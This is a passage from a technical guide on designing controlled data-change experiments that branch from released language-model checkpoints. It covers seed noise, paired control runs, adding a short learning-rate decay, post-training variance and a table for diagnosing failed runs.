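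The formula assumes that the researcher already knows σ from other runs. Estimating σ from only three runs per arm adds enough uncertainty to raise the threshold from 4.6 to about 6.1 points. The 3.8-point loss on MMLU has a standard error of about 1.7 points, which is too large to rule out chance with three runs per arm. The 13.8-point loss with BM25 is much larger than noise would explain.

Repeating the runs doesn't make up for a small test. Nadkarni and colleagues had only 47 OpenBookQA questions for the smaller model, so each question was worth 2.1 points, and only 18 sentence pairs on female stereotypes for the larger one. Extra runs give a more precise estimate of how the change affects those 18 pairs, but they can't show whether it would affect other sentences the same way.

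Reruns from one checkpoint also share their earlier training, and a model with different starting weights might respond differently to the data change. *PolyPythias* compares models that differ in both starting weights and the arrangement of the data. It measures how often their answers agree using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. On two science tests, kappa between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there until the end of training. If chance alone would produce 25% agreement, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to about 62% of the questions. Models with nearly equal total scores can therefore disagree on more than a third of the questions, so a list of answers that changed between two arms is weak evidence of a data effect without the same list for two control runs.

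Gender-bias scores varied widely between seeds. The researchers attribute this more to unreliable tests than to real differences in bias, which is a reason to be cautious about any single-run result on those tests.

Occasionally a whole run goes wrong. At 410 million parameters, two of the ten runs with different seeds had loss spikes and finished with unusually low scores. The researchers could distinguish these runs from the others using statistics of the weights, but they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict the final result reliably. If the only treated run had a spike, the effect would look like harm from the changed data. The experimenter should decide before training how to handle spikes and apply the same rule to treated and control runs.

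When an experiment branches from several PolyPythias models, each model should supply both a treated and a control run. Subtracting the control result from the treated result within each pair removes most of the difference between the starting models. The remaining variation is in the effect itself, and the standard error of the mean effect is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs.

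A test whose score varies a lot between neighbouring checkpoints of one run will probably also vary a lot between runs. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained ten 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights and ten that differed only in data order. Across benchmarks, both kinds of noise correlated closely with the variation between the last few checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86, respectively). Researchers can therefore use checkpoint variation to help rank tests by noise, but its standard deviation may not equal the one between runs, so the formula still needs reruns.

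Heineman and colleagues also found that averaging scores over several checkpoints made small experiments better at predicting large ones. In a branch, this means saving several checkpoints near the horizon and averaging their scores over the same steps in both arms. Averaging smooths out the jumps within each run but doesn't remove a lasting difference between two runs. It may not be suitable for a window of 150 steps, because the model changes too much over that window.

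### The missing final decay

A branch that stops partway misses the final drop in the learning rate. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, measured how much this can matter. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion and 40 billion tokens, each with its own full learning-rate schedule, and took checkpoints at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. They then fine-tuned all four models for one pass over the same 100,000 mathematics examples.

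| Model | General tests, before fine-tuning | Easiest mathematics problems, one attempt | Same problems, sixteen attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20B tokens, complete run | 46.4% | 2.8% | 17.9% |
| 20B tokens, slice of longer run | 46.1% | 2.5% | 11.4% |
| 40B tokens, complete run | 49.4% | 3.0% | 18.0% |
| 40B tokens, slice of longer run | 49.1% | 1.4% | 9.4% |

*In the last column, a problem counts as solved if any of the sixteen attempts is right.*

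Before fine-tuning, the slices were only about 0.3 points behind, but afterwards the 40-billion-token slice solved roughly half as many problems in sixteen attempts as the complete run. Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to the missing decay and to differences in data repetition. Some of it could also be chance, since the 40-billion-token slice did worse than the 20-billion-token one, the opposite of what we would expect if more training helps.

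Comparing a treated branch stopped at 40 billion tokens with a model that had completed a run of that length could therefore show a gap of 8 or 9 points that has nothing to do with the data. Stopping both arms at the same step avoids that mistake. But both models are still unfinished, and the difference between them may grow, shrink or disappear once the learning rate falls.

The remedy is to give both arms the same short decay:

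1. Stop both arms at the horizon and save their complete states, so that either can continue later.
2. From a copy of each, lower the learning rate in a straight line to zero over perhaps a tenth of the steps trained so far.
3. Test the models before and after the decay.

Training a branch of Pythia 6.9B from step 14,000 to step 28,000 would take about 1,060 H100 hours, and a decay of 2,800 steps would add about 210 per arm. A released checkpoint can still supply the control if it meets the conditions above, as in Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment, and the control arm then needs only the decay run.

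Text used during the learning-rate decay can have an unusually strong influence on the result, so the researcher has to choose it carefully. If the proposal is to change the data throughout training, the treated arm should keep the changed data at the same share as before. If the aim is to test whether an earlier change lasts, both arms should get the same unchanged batches during the decay. A researcher who confuses the two designs could mistake an effect of the final stage for evidence about early training.

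Adding a learning-rate decay isn't always worthwhile. At step 6,000, a decay lasting a tenth of the training so far would take 600 steps, longer than any of the windows in *Rewriting History*. For a narrow question about what a model learns from 500 steps of data, it is better to compare the arms without a decay. Even for longer branches, a short decay is only a partial substitute for a complete run. The complete runs in *EvoLM* lowered the learning rate on their own schedules, so we can't tell from the comparison whether a brief decay at the end would have closed the gap.

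If the question concerns an assistant, post-training comes after the decay. Both arms need the same examples in the same order, with the same settings. Post-training adds its own noise, though, and repeating it from one branch doesn't reduce the noise from pretraining. With *n* branches per arm and *m* post-training runs from each, the standard error of the arm's average score is

√(σ₁² / *n* + σ₂² / (*n* · *m*))

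where σ₁ is the standard deviation between branches and σ₂ the one between post-training runs. Suppose these are 2 and 3 points. Ten post-training runs from a single branch give a standard error of 2.2 points. The same ten runs divided among five branches give 1.3 points, at the price of four more branches. Short branches often take much less compute than post-training, so the extra ones may be the cheaper way to reduce the noise.

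### Finding out what went wrong

Most failures are easier to detect before the main runs begin. The researcher should first restart on the original data for a short stretch, then compare the edited batches with the originals token by token. Two extra arms help interpret the results. A placebo arm replaces the same number of randomly chosen tokens with other ordinary text, which shows how much replacement alone affects the results. A high-dose arm applies a much stronger version of the change, as Nadkarni and colleagues did when they removed every document that named either half of a fact. If even that arm shows no effect, the test or the choice of documents is probably at fault.

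| Failure | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Loss jump at restart | The loss on the first original batches is well above the published curve. | Check the learning rate, step counter, precision and optimizer state. If part of the state is missing, warm up both arms in the same way and rerun the control. |
| Drift in unrelated benchmarks | The treated arm moves on tests that the change shouldn't affect, by more than control reruns differ from each other. | Compare it with a placebo arm. If only the treated arm drifts, use replacement text closer in style and quality to the original, or change less data. |
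| Changed token counts | The edited data are longer or shorter, so later text moves into different sequences or steps. | Match each replacement to the length of the gap and check the total for every batch before training. |
| Shifted data order | Unchanged sequences no longer appear at the same steps in both arms. | Edit the tokenized batches in place, without shuffling or packing them again. Restore the position in the data and compare checksums of the unchanged sequences. |
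| Replacement text that reintroduces the topic | A search or classifier finds the topic in the edited batches, and the effect is weaker than expected. | Run the original filter on the replacements, include paraphrases in the search, and read a sample by hand. |
| Null result from too small a dose | The arms look alike, but the smallest detectable effect is large, or a high-dose arm shows a clear difference. | Count the changed tokens, then lengthen the branch, raise the dose, add repeats or use a finer measure. Report the smallest detectable effect along with the null result. |
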